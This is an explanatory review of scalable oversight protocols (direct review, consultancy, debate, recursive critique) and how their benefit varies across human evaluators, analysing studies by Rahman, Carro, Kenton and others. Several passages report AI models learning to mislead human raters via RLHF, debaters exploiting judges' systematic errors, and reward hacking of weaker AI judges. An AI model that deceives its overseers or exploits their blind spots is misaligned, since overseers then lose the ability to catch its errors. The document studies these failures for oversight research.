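# Which scalable oversight protocols suit which human evaluators?

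## What are the protocols, and what would it mean for one to suit a particular evaluator?

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose outputs the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. A scalable oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that sets what a person sees, what they may ask and what they must decide when they judge an AI system's answer. Researchers usually compare protocols by averaging results over everyone in an experiment, which can hide differences between people. A protocol might help novices but do little for experts, or help people who start with a true belief but fail those who start with a false one.

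AI developers use human judgement both to train models and to check them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model until its outputs score well. Developers also ask people to mark samples of a finished system's answers as right or wrong. Both uses assume that a person can tell a good answer from a bad one. This is often reasonable, since judging tends to be easier than doing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a simulated robot's backflip, which a person could not steer but can easily rate. But if an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice, the rating rewards the flaw along with the rest of the answer.

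In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a small language model's answers to questions about long passages, before and after RLHF. Each evaluator had three minutes, the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. When the model was trained on a reward built from general chat preferences, people approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. With a reward fitted to the task itself, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The models were small by present standards and the evaluators had little time, so the figures do not carry over to current systems. The mechanism is more general, because training for approval rewards a mistake the rater cannot see as much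 as a correct answer.

Evaluators can fall short for different reasons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes raters who lack some of the relevant information from raters who find the task too difficult to evaluate well. Quotations from a document may help a person who has not read it, but they may do much less for someone who has the document open and cannot follow it.

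### One question under each protocol

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments based on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For supersonic flight, one question was whether the aircraft in an accident in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. It was on a commercial flight. Suppose the evaluator believes that supersonic airliners never existed, and therefore leans towards the test flight.

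In *direct review* she sees the question and the AI system's answer, perhaps with a short explanation, and decides whether the answer is right. If the system answers that it was a test flight, because no supersonic aircraft ever entered airline service, the answer fits what she already thinks, and nothing on her screen contradicts it. Some versions of direct review let the evaluator consult sources, and a quick search would settle this question if she thought to do one. The evaluators in the RLHF experiment above were doing direct review with this kind of help. One group had the full passage, and another, which judged computer programs, could write and run its own tests, but they still made many mistakes.

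*Consultancy* replaces the bare answer with a conversation. One AI system, the consultant, argues for an answer. The evaluator, called the judge in the literature on consultancy and debate, questions the consultant and chooses an answer after a fixed number of rounds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits Julian Michael and colleagues with introducing the procedure in 2023 as a baseline for debate. In most experiments, the researchers assign the consultant's answer so that it argues for the right one half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues ran such consultancies in three rounds in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). The judge recorded a first answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, read the consultant's opening argument and raised questions, read the replies and a last piece of evidence, and then gave a final answer with a written reason.

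In the aircraft example, the coin may assign the consultant to argue for "test flight". The judge then reads a fluent case for an error she already believes, and her main protection is to ask something the consultant cannot answer well, such as which company was operating the aircraft. Because a coin picked the side, the side the consultant argues for is no evidence of which answer is correct, and a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) says the design simulates a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

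In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it chose itself instead of one assigned by a coin flip, so it is right as often as the model is. Kenton and colleagues, who used language models as judges in place of people, obtained their open consultancies by keeping only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. That answer was correct on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without a text and 71% of questions with images. A judge could therefore reach 88% on the questions about a text by agreeing every time. This would be pure *deference*, which means accepting an AI's answer because it came from the AI, without an independent reason. Our evaluator will probably end up with the truth if the model knows about the accident. But if the model shares her error, she hears the same unopposed case for the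 test flight as before, and this time trusting the consultant has usually given her the right answer.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. One has to defend the commercial flight and the other the test flight, and the judge chooses between them. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters wrote simultaneously, seeing only the earlier rounds, and the judge read the finished transcript. In Rahman and colleagues' version, the judge also took a turn in each round and could question either side. Even if the evaluator knows nothing about aviation, she can see that one debater has named an airline and a destination and that the other has not explained them away.

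Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly. Their proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treated as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

The same paper contains the seed of *recursive critique*. If an answer may have a flaw that people miss, an AI system can point the flaw out; but the alleged flaw may itself be hard to assess, so somebody has to criticise the criticism, and so on. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, turned this into a protocol with defined levels. A response to a question Q consists of a line of reasoning and an answer. A first-order critique takes in the question and two responses:

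C¹(Q, R₁, R₂) → (T¹, A¹)

Here T¹ is the critic's reasoning and A¹ is the critic's own answer to Q. A second-order critique takes in two of those critiques as well:

C²(Q, R₁, R₂, C₁, C₂) → (T², A²)

Higher orders continue the pattern. Suppose one AI response puts the aircraft on a commercial flight, another puts it on a test flight, and two AI critiques compare the responses. A second-order evaluator reads all four texts, weighs the critiques against each other, and answers the original question. Evaluators answer that same question at every level, so their accuracy can be compared across levels. Unlike debate, which always includes a defender of the correct answer, recursive critique is defined in a way that allows both responses to be wrong in the same way.

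Published experiments depart considerably from these definitions, so two experiments called debate can give their judges rather different material to evaluate. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues includes an open debate, in which one debater defends the answer its model would have chosen and an opponent defends the other. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge evaluates one proposed answer and a critic takes a stance on it, so the critic acts more like a verifier than an advocate.

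### Accuracy and the baselines

*Accuracy* is the share of judgements that match the true answer. The *no-help baseline* is the accuracy of the same kind of evaluator with no assistance from an AI system. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) writes the judge's baseline as

Acc_J = E[1{J₀(x) = C}]

where x is the question, J₀(x) is the judge's answer before the exchange begins, C is the correct answer, the bracketed term is 1 when the two agree and 0 when they do not, and E stands for the average over questions. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. The baseline matters because a score of 70% after a debate is a large gain for someone who would have scored 50% alone, and no gain for someone who would have scored 70%.

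There are two common ways to get a baseline. Kenton and colleagues added a condition in which the judge answers with no AI help, which they called direct question-answering. This differs from direct review, where the evaluator has an AI answer to check. Two other studies, by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, asked each judge for an answer before the protocol began and again at the end. This before-and-after design gives a baseline for every person, which is needed to compare kinds of evaluator. The drawback is that people who have committed to an answer may defend it.

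A low baseline can make a protocol look better than it is. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the AI debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judges could not. Judges answering alone have little to go on in that setup, so almost any protocol that gives them relevant quotations should improve their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues therefore added a second baseline for their questions about texts, in which the judge read the article. Every judge model did better in this baseline than in any other condition, including debate.

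The *protocol advantage* is accuracy under one protocol minus accuracy under another, for the same kind of evaluator. Its size depends heavily on the protocol that one subtracts, and consultancy is the awkward case. Imagine a judge who is right 85% of the time when the consultant is right, and 35% of the time when the consultant is wrong. If the consultant is right with frequency r, her accuracy is

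0.85r + 0.35(1 − r)

Under assigned consultancy r is 0.5 and she scores 60%. Under open consultancy with a model that is right 88% of the time she scores 79%. She has not become any better at catching errors. A debate in which she scored 70% would beat assigned consultancy by ten points and lose to open consultancy by nine. (Real judges may do worse than this in open consultancy when the consultant is wrong. Kenton and colleagues found so with their language models, and suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average.)

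Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using assigned consultancy as a baseline because a debate can beat it just by showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Their more basic objection is to accuracy as a measure. If an AI system chose its answer freely and the judge always believed it, the protocol would score very well with present models, which mostly answer truthfully, even though nobody would be overseeing anything. They propose instead the agent score difference, which is the log of the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an AI system has argued for it, minus the log of the probability that she gives to the false answer after a system has argued for that. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. If the judge believes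 everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

The objection is strong for training, where the purpose of a protocol is to reward honesty. For someone who only wants the right answer today, accuracy is still the right measure, and it is what the human experiments mostly report. A good compromise is to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI system was right and cases where it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues did this for open consultancy and found that their judges were about equally convinced whether the system was right or wrong.

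### When a protocol suits an evaluator

The theory behind debate gives little guidance on who should use it. In their formal analysis, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that reads a statement and returns true or false. They assume that H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Judging directly, H can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. With perfect debaters, it can settle problems in PSPACE, which contains NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more. But the analysis uses only one H for each problem and gives it no specialism or opinions, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between experts and novices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related worry that current protocols assume a single human can judge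 each subtask clearly and correctly, when human experts will probably disagree about some subtasks of hard research questions.

The vocabulary for measuring whether a protocol suits a particular group of evaluators comes from clinical trials, where doctors have long wanted to know whether a treatment works better for some patients than for others. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, define an *interaction* as the difference between the effects of an intervention in different subgroups. For oversight, an interaction is a difference between groups in the protocol advantage. A difference in skill alone is not an interaction. If experts score 90% under both debate and direct review, and novices score 60% under both, there is no interaction, because the choice of protocol makes no difference to either group.

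Table A gives invented results for an experiment that does have an interaction.

| Table A (invented) | Debate | Direct review | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 62% | +8 points |
| Group 2 | 68% | 64% | +4 points |

If group 1 gains eight points from debate and group 2 gains four, the interaction is four points. Debate is the better protocol for both groups, so anyone choosing on accuracy alone would use it for everyone regardless of group, even though it helps group 1 twice as much. In the human study by Rahman and colleagues, which compared debate with assigned consultancy, the averages for the two belief groups followed this pattern.

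In table B only the second row is different.

| Table B (invented) | Debate | Direct review | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 62% | +8 points |
| Group 2 | 64% | 68% | −4 points |

In table B the sign changes, so group 1 should have debate and group 2 should have direct review, and whoever assigns the protocols needs to know which group each person belongs to. This is a *crossover interaction*, in which different protocols are best for different groups. Statisticians also call it qualitative or disordinal, and they call the pattern in table A quantitative or ordinal. Dusseldorp, Doove and van Mechelen (2015), in *Quint*, a paper on software for finding such subgroups, consider quantitative interactions less consequential in practice because the sensible policy is still to give everyone the same treatment. White and Elbourne use a looser definition of a qualitative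 interaction, which also includes cases where a treatment helps one subgroup and has no effect on the other.

Crossovers are also more robust findings. White and Elbourne point out that changing the measure, for example from differences in percentage points to ratios, can usually remove a quantitative interaction but not a qualitative one. The quantitative interaction in Table A is an exception. Both of group 2's scores lie between group 1's two scores, so group 1 will have the larger gap on any scale that keeps the scores in order. The relative size of the two gaps can still change with the scale, so "twice as much" is a weaker claim than it looks.

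We can say that a protocol *suits* a kind of evaluator, then, only if the results follow the pattern in table B, or if the protocol's advantage differs enough between groups to change which protocol we would choose once cost is counted. Cost can justify using different protocols for different groups even in table A. Suppose that a debate takes more of an evaluator's time than a direct review, and that the organisation paying for it considers the extra time worthwhile only if debate produces at least six more correct judgements per hundred. Debate meets that threshold for group 1, where it adds eight, but not for group 2, where it adds four. Group 2 should then review answers directly, even though debate would make its members more accurate. If the threshold were three, both groups should use debate, and if it were ten, neither should.

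Protocols can take enough time and effort for this to matter. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about eleven minutes for a single claim. In the recursive-critique study, Wen and colleagues estimated that a first-order critique takes about three times the effort of a single response, counting the texts it builds on, and that second-order and third-order critiques take about five and seven times the effort. This is a lot of work when humans write the texts, but when AI systems write them, little human effort remains beyond the evaluator's reading time. If group 2 did better with direct review by half a point, that crossover might be too small to justify sorting people into groups. Dusseldorp and colleagues allow for such cases with an optional third class of patients, for whom the difference between treatments is negligible.

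The required improvement can also differ between evaluators. If group 2 consists of specialists whose time costs three times as much as group 1's, the same extra minutes of debate must produce three times the improvement to justify the expense.

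## Why might the same protocol help one evaluator and not another?

People may misjudge an AI system's answer even when they have the information they need and can follow it. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point to people's biases, and Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), count limited attention among the bottlenecks in human supervision. Evaluators differ in their biases and attention as well as in knowledge and skill. The traits most likely to matter are a person's starting belief, knowledge of the subject, confidence, readiness to defer, willingness to make an effort, reading fluency and practice at judging. Each trait can be used to predict who should benefit from which protocol, but few of these predictions have been tested.

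### Starting belief

A small model of belief updating is useful here. The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A judge with no idea either way has log-odds of 0. If she leans towards the true answer her log-odds are positive, and if she leans towards the false one they are negative. By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds:

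final log-odds of the true answer = starting log-odds + weight × net evidence

Net evidence is the protocol's support for the true answer minus its support for the false one. The weight is how much a given judge counts that evidence, with 1 meaning in full.

Suppose a debate about the aircraft accident supplies net evidence of +0.8 in log-odds, which should multiply a judge's odds on the truth by about 2.2. Two judges both start out believing, wrongly, that it was a test flight. One starts at −1, a 27% belief in the truth, and ends at −0.2, or 45%, so she still gives the wrong answer. The other starts at −0.5, or 38%, and ends at +0.3, or 57%, so he switches to the right one. Both moved by the same amount, but an experimenter who scored only their answers would conclude that debate worked for one and failed for the other. Two people, or two groups, can therefore show unequal gains in accuracy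 even if they use evidence in the same way.

With evidence of this strength, only judges who initially give the true answer a probability between 31% and 50% can gain. Judges who start lower will still answer wrongly after seeing the evidence, and those who start higher are already right. A group's gain in accuracy is therefore the share of its members who start inside the range. If the net evidence is the same on every question and everyone gives it the same positive weight, the protocol that supplies more of it is at least as good for every judge. Different starting beliefs can then change how much a judge benefits from that protocol (an interaction), but they can't make the other protocol better for anyone (a crossover).

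Sometimes the debater with the false answer argues better. If seven debates in ten supply +0.8 and the other three supply −0.8, judges who start at −0.5 and judges who start at +0.5 will both be right 70% of the time. The first group was always wrong before the debates, so its accuracy rises by 70 percentage points. The second was always right, so its accuracy falls by 30. Judges who start at −1 or +1 never change their answers, so their accuracy stays the same. The effect differs between these groups even though every judge handles evidence in the same way.

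To tell whether evaluators differ in their starting beliefs or in how they use evidence, a researcher needs to know how strongly each person believed the answer before and after. Carro and colleagues came close by asking their judges for a confidence score from 0 to 100 both times. But 0 meant "not at all confident", which with two possible answers is presumably a 50% belief, and 100 taken literally would mean infinite log-odds. Converting these scores to log-odds therefore requires an assumption about what people meant by them.

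Researchers may also record a judge's belief about the general topic rather than about the specific question she has to answer. Rahman and colleagues point out that a judge who correctly believes that masks protect against COVID-19 may still struggle with the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, which is true but sounds like a criticism of masks. This judge counts as having correct beliefs about the topic, but she could still start with negative log-odds on the question.

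### Confirmation bias

The weight can vary from person to person. A judge who starts at −0.5 and gives the evidence half weight ends at −0.1, so she stays wrong where a judge who gave it full weight would switch. Confirmation bias is a special case in which the weight depends on whether the evidence agrees with what the judge already thinks. To model it, we have to split the net evidence into the case for the true answer, worth say +2.0, and the case for the false answer, worth −1.2, which again add up to +0.8. Two judges start at −0.5. One counts all the evidence in full, and the other counts whatever contradicts her at half its value.

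| Final log-odds (invented) | Even-handed judge | Judge with confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | +0.3, right | −0.7, wrong |
| Consultant argues for the true answer | +1.5, right | +0.5, right |
| Consultant argues for the false answer | −1.7, wrong | −1.7, wrong |

Under assigned consultancy both judges are right half the time. Debate raises the even-handed judge to 100% and lowers the biased one to zero, a crossover interaction. The biased judge counts the true case at only half its value, which is still enough to persuade her when she hears it alone. In a debate she also hears the false case, which she counts in full, and her belief in the truth falls from 38% to 33%. This result depends on the numbers, since debate would lead her to the truth as well if the false case were worth less than 0.5.

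The strength of this bias in practice therefore matters a good deal. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deans-Browne and Singmann, which found that people judged everyday arguments more by their own prior beliefs than by the arguments' quality. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, notes that researchers have studied such biases widely in other work on people and AI but have seldom looked at how they affect oversight.

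### Knowledge and confidence

Knowledge of the subject affects how much a protocol helps in two ways. Experts usually start nearer the truth, which leaves less for a protocol to add, but they are also better at telling real facts from invented ones, so they should get more out of the same transcript. We therefore can't predict who gains more without knowing what makes the task hard. Novices should gain more when people get a question wrong because they lack a fact that the protocol supplies, while experts should gain more when people get it wrong because they can't follow the reasoning.

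Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps judges more when it gives them information they lack than when it has to change a belief they already hold. This fits the model. A judge who knows nothing about supersonic aircraft starts at 0, and the same +0.8 takes her to 69%. They also note that in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate could lower the accuracy of language models acting as judges, both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. If people behaved the same way, those with some knowledge of the subject would gain most from debate, while complete novices and experts who know as much as the debaters would gain least. Carro and colleagues call their reading tentative, and their lay judges did gain from debate.

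An evaluator may also have expertise in only part of a question. Irving and Askell give the example of medical malpractice, where the answer may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. A doctor judging a debate about malpractice would be a novice on the legal part.

Novices can fail in a way that the model leaves out. Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates between people about theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. In one of them the judge barely took part, misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. Irving and Askell fixed the problem in a second debate by letting the judge ask questions throughout. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that novices should gain more than experts from questioning the debaters, because they are more likely to have misunderstood something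 basic. That prediction is worth testing.

In the model, a judge's confidence is the distance between their starting log-odds and zero. Less confident judges should therefore change their answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the less confident judges gained more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Deference, effort and practice

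Some people judge an argument partly by its source. In its 2025 research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether people with AI assistance tend to ignore it or "follow it slavishly", compared with how much they should rely on it given its accuracy. In direct review and consultancy, a person who always agrees with the AI is only as accurate as its answers, and a person who always ignores it gains nothing. In a debate, nobody can simply agree with the AI, because two AI systems disagree. For people who tend to defer to AI, debate should therefore improve accuracy when the AI is often wrong and reduce it when the AI is nearly always right.

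A person who is used to deferring still has to choose between the debaters, and she may go by their manner. AISI observes that people without expertise can judge how trustworthy human experts are from the tone, confidence or crispness of their writing, but it leaves open whether AI systems give similar signals. If both debaters are copies of one model, they will probably sound much the same, so their manner would tell her very little.

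The effect of an evaluator's effort is harder to establish. Irving and Askell expect that people answering a question directly mostly use fast, intuitive judgement. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists the tendency to stop searching after finding something good enough as a known distortion of judgement. A debate transcript of several hundred words or a stack of critiques gives people many chances to stop early. People who enjoy hard thinking might read to the end and gain from the later rounds, while others might settle on an answer after the opening arguments. By the same reasoning, slow readers and people reading in a second language might do better with a short direct review.

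Both ideas are conjectures that still need to be tested in an oversight experiment. An experiment could distinguish between them by letting some evaluators hear the transcript read aloud, which should help people who struggle with reading but not people who would rather not think about the question. Giving evaluators more time may not help, since AISI cites work which found that it is best to decide quickly on very hard choices as well as very easy ones.

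Evidence from forecasting and law is mixed on whether practice makes people better judges. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later. Irving and Askell hope that researchers could find or train "superjudges" for debate in the same way. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, is less encouraging. It lists experiments in which jurors and professional magistrates showed confirmation bias, anchoring (being pulled towards a number mentioned earlier) and sensitivity to how a question is framed. Experience on the bench evidently does not remove these errors. One possible reason for the difference is that forecasters eventually learn what happened,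 whereas magistrates may never find out that a verdict was wrong. If so, practice should make people better judges only when they learn the correct answers afterwards.

Skill at judging may also be separate from knowledge. Irving and Askell note that expertise often doesn't transfer between fields, but that the ability to evaluate arguments might. They also cite evidence that expert political forecasters can do worse than non-experts. A study that selects experts based on their degrees may therefore miss the best debate judges.

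### Sensitivity and bias

Several of these traits can produce the same accuracy for different reasons, so accuracy alone will not tell them apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty, splits performance into two parts. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell true from false. *Bias*, in this technical sense, is a tendency to lean towards one answer whatever the evidence. For a person who accepts or rejects AI answers in direct review, let H be the share of correct answers she accepts and F the share of wrong answers she accepts. Then

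sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting.

A trusting reviewer might accept 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, while a neutral reviewer accepts 69% and 31%. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, the trusting reviewer scores 67% and the neutral one 69%. If nine in ten are correct, the trusting reviewer scores 81% and the neutral one still 69%. A comparison on the second set of answers would make trusting people look like much better reviewers, but only because a tendency to accept answers raises scores when the AI is usually right.

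Starting belief and deference mainly affect bias, since both favour an answer before the evidence comes in. Knowledge and practice should mainly affect sensitivity. A protocol that makes people more sensitive can improve their verdicts on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas one that only makes them more sceptical will catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. The forum essay *Can we trust the judge* proposes using signal detection theory to model the human judges in debate experiments, but most reports of human debates still give only accuracy.

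### Errors that a debater can learn to exploit

So far, each protocol has given every judge the same evidence. In training, the evidence would depend on the judge, because developers would reward the debaters for winning and the debaters would adapt to whoever was judging. Irving and Askell argue that debate would then amplify the judge's good or bad tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once somebody reveals the bias could reach better answers than she would alone, but one who is happy to have it confirmed would teach the debaters to confirm it. They suggest that debate may work only for judges above some threshold of ability. That would be a crossover interaction, with debate better than unaided judgement for judges above the threshold and worse for those below it. They describe the threshold as "only intuition" and give two reasons why the idea might fail. The range of ability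 between where debate fails and where it works could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much by question that even strong judges would often fall short.

When debaters can adapt to a judge, her systematic errors are much more dangerous than random ones. Suppose two judges each decide 70% of debates correctly in an experiment. The first makes her mistakes at random. The second always believes a false answer when it comes with an official-looking statistic, which happens in 30% of the debates, and makes no other mistakes. If developers then trained debaters against the first judge, no style of argument would raise the false answer's chance of winning above 30%, so honesty would remain the better strategy. If they trained debaters against the second judge, those arguing for false answers would learn to quote an official-looking statistic every time, and the judge's accuracy would fall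 towards zero.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that when AI systems that do research are trained for human approval, their mistakes become concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Experts can share such errors too. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that most nineteenth-century physicists accepted without good evidence.

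*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) applies the argument to debate. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic judge errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, a risk that diverse juries might reduce. It also argues that a protocol must withstand the worst claims an adversary could reach. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiment, which assigned debaters fixed statements, measures only judges' average performance. The same limit applies to any experiment whose debaters have not trained against the people judging them.

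*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker language model to judge a stronger one in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model's ratings replace people's. Debate training led to less exploitation of the judge than ordinary RLAIF did. But the researchers think debaters will still learn to exploit the judge with current models and protocols, unless developers restrict what debaters can do. Persuading a judge to adopt the true solution seemed considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or using the judge's blind spots. People presumably have different blind spots, so a restriction that protects an AI judge may not protect a person.

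These theorists all ask for experiments on people. AISI wants researchers to run oversight protocols with human participants and check whether small changes in the input greatly change the outcome. It mentions earlier human studies at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Irving and Askell set out seven questions for social scientists, including how good people are at judging by default, whether we can tell good judges from bad ones and whether training helps. None of the seven is about whether someone who judges debates badly might do well under a different protocol. AISI similarly suggests ways to handle individual differences, such as giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Both agendas are mostly about finding better judges or improving existing ones for whichever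 protocol is in use.

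## Do judges with different prior beliefs gain differently from debate?

Two experiments with people bear directly on whether a judge's prior beliefs change how much debate helps. Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues asked people with true or false beliefs about ten scientific and technological developments to judge statements about them. Both compared debate with assigned consultancy. (Both also tried language models as judges, but the results below are all from people.)

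In the first experiment, debate's advantage over consultancy looked larger for the mainstream group, whose views fit the scientific consensus. In the second, the people with false beliefs gained most. Both differences between groups could be due to chance, and the two experiments agree more closely when we compare judges by the answer they started with.

### Mainstream and skeptical judges

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They classed people as skeptical if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Several rounds of screening left 34 skeptical judges and 34 mainstream ones. The claims came from a pool of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that talking can produce droplets small enough to stay in the air for eight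 to 14 minutes. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judges saw only the arguments. The experiment produced 448 usable debates and 448 usable consultancies.

| Protocol and group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 points |
| Debate, skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 points |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 points |
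| Consultancy, skeptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 points |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate. Mainstream judges were therefore 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while the difference for skeptical judges was only 4.7 points. The paper's abstract describes the 15.2 points as an improvement for mainstream judges, though about half of it is accuracy they lost through consultancy rather than gained from debate.

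The researchers tested the interaction with a logistic regression, which works with odds instead of percentages. In the raw results, the odds of a correct final answer are about 1.9 times as high after debate as after consultancy for mainstream judges, and about 1.2 times as high for skeptical judges. The first ratio is about 1.6 times the second. The regression, which also accounted for each person's experience with language models and the fact that each person judged several claims, estimated this figure at 1.55, where 1 would mean no interaction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13), so the data are compatible with a debate advantage that is much larger for mainstream judges than for skeptical judges, the same for both, or slightly smaller for mainstream judges. Rahman and colleagues write that debate "may equalize performance across belief groups", but in the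 heading of the same passage they state this as a fact, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

Debate's advantage was statistically significant for mainstream judges (p < 0.01) but not for skeptical ones (p = 0.2). These separate tests don't show that the two advantages differ significantly from each other. A figure caption also gives p < 0.01 for the skeptical group, but the main text's p = 0.2 must be closer to the correct value, because debate's 4.7-point advantage in that group is only about one standard error with 216 debates and 221 consultancies.

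### Why consultancy affected the two groups differently

Rahman and colleagues also divided the consultancies by whether the consultant argued for or against the judge's first answer. When the consultant agreed with the judge, overall accuracy changed little, from 60.0% to 61.3%. When the consultant disagreed, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, while skeptical judges' accuracy rose from 59.8% to 65.4%. The final accuracies below are also split by whether the consultant was right.

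| Consultant's position | Mainstream judges | Skeptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the judge and is right | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Agrees with the judge and is wrong | 9.3% | 27.7% |
| Disagrees with the judge and is right | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Disagrees with the judge and is wrong | 39.5% | 60.9% |

The last row accounts for most of the difference. In these sessions the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Mainstream judges kept the right answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for skeptical judges.

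In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI consultants often persuaded judges who disagreed with them, even though the consultants' positions were assigned at random. We calculate from the paper's session counts that a consultant who contradicted the judge changed the judge's answer in 66% of sessions with mainstream judges and 52% of sessions with skeptical ones. These rates cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that disagreement with the consultant often triggered resistance.

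By the same counts, mainstream judges were evidently more willing than skeptical judges to go along with the AI consultant. Mainstream judges were right in 86% of sessions when the consultant was right and in 29% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 47% for skeptical judges. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts of the pandemic also distrust a fluent AI adviser, but the researchers did not measure trust, so this is a guess.

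This willingness greatly reduces accuracy under assigned consultancy, because the consultant is wrong half the time. On these figures, if the consultant were right about 81% of the time, both groups would score about 75% after consultancy. That is higher than either group scored after debate, and the extra advantage of debate for mainstream judges would almost disappear. This calculation assumes that people would treat a mostly reliable consultant as they treated this one, and that its mistakes would be no more convincing. Still, it suggests that the apparent interaction depends more on the choice of baseline than on how mainstream and skeptical people handle a debate.

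Another weakness of the experiment is that the judges were more practised, and probably more careful, in the debates than in the consultancies. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' first answers were hardly better (63.2% correct before debate, compared with 61.4% before consultancy), but care and practice may matter more when questioning an AI system than when making a first guess.

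If practice and selection helped both belief groups equally, they would inflate debate's overall advantage without making it differ much between the groups. But if the mainstream group originally had more careless judges, and the researchers left those judges out of the debates, selection alone could make debate look especially good for that group.

Rahman and colleagues also acknowledge that their judges were English speakers living in the United States who did not represent its population, that every claim was simply true or false, and that the results may not extend to other subjects. Debate's overall advantage does seem to vary by subject. The conference version adds claims about climate change, and its abstract reports an advantage of 4 to 10 points, where 10 is the figure for COVID-19.

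### Judges with true and false beliefs about a technology

Carro and colleagues avoided order effects by giving each person only one session. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. In the two of the five conditions that matter most here, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant. In a third, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. The other two added a discussion with other people or with language models.

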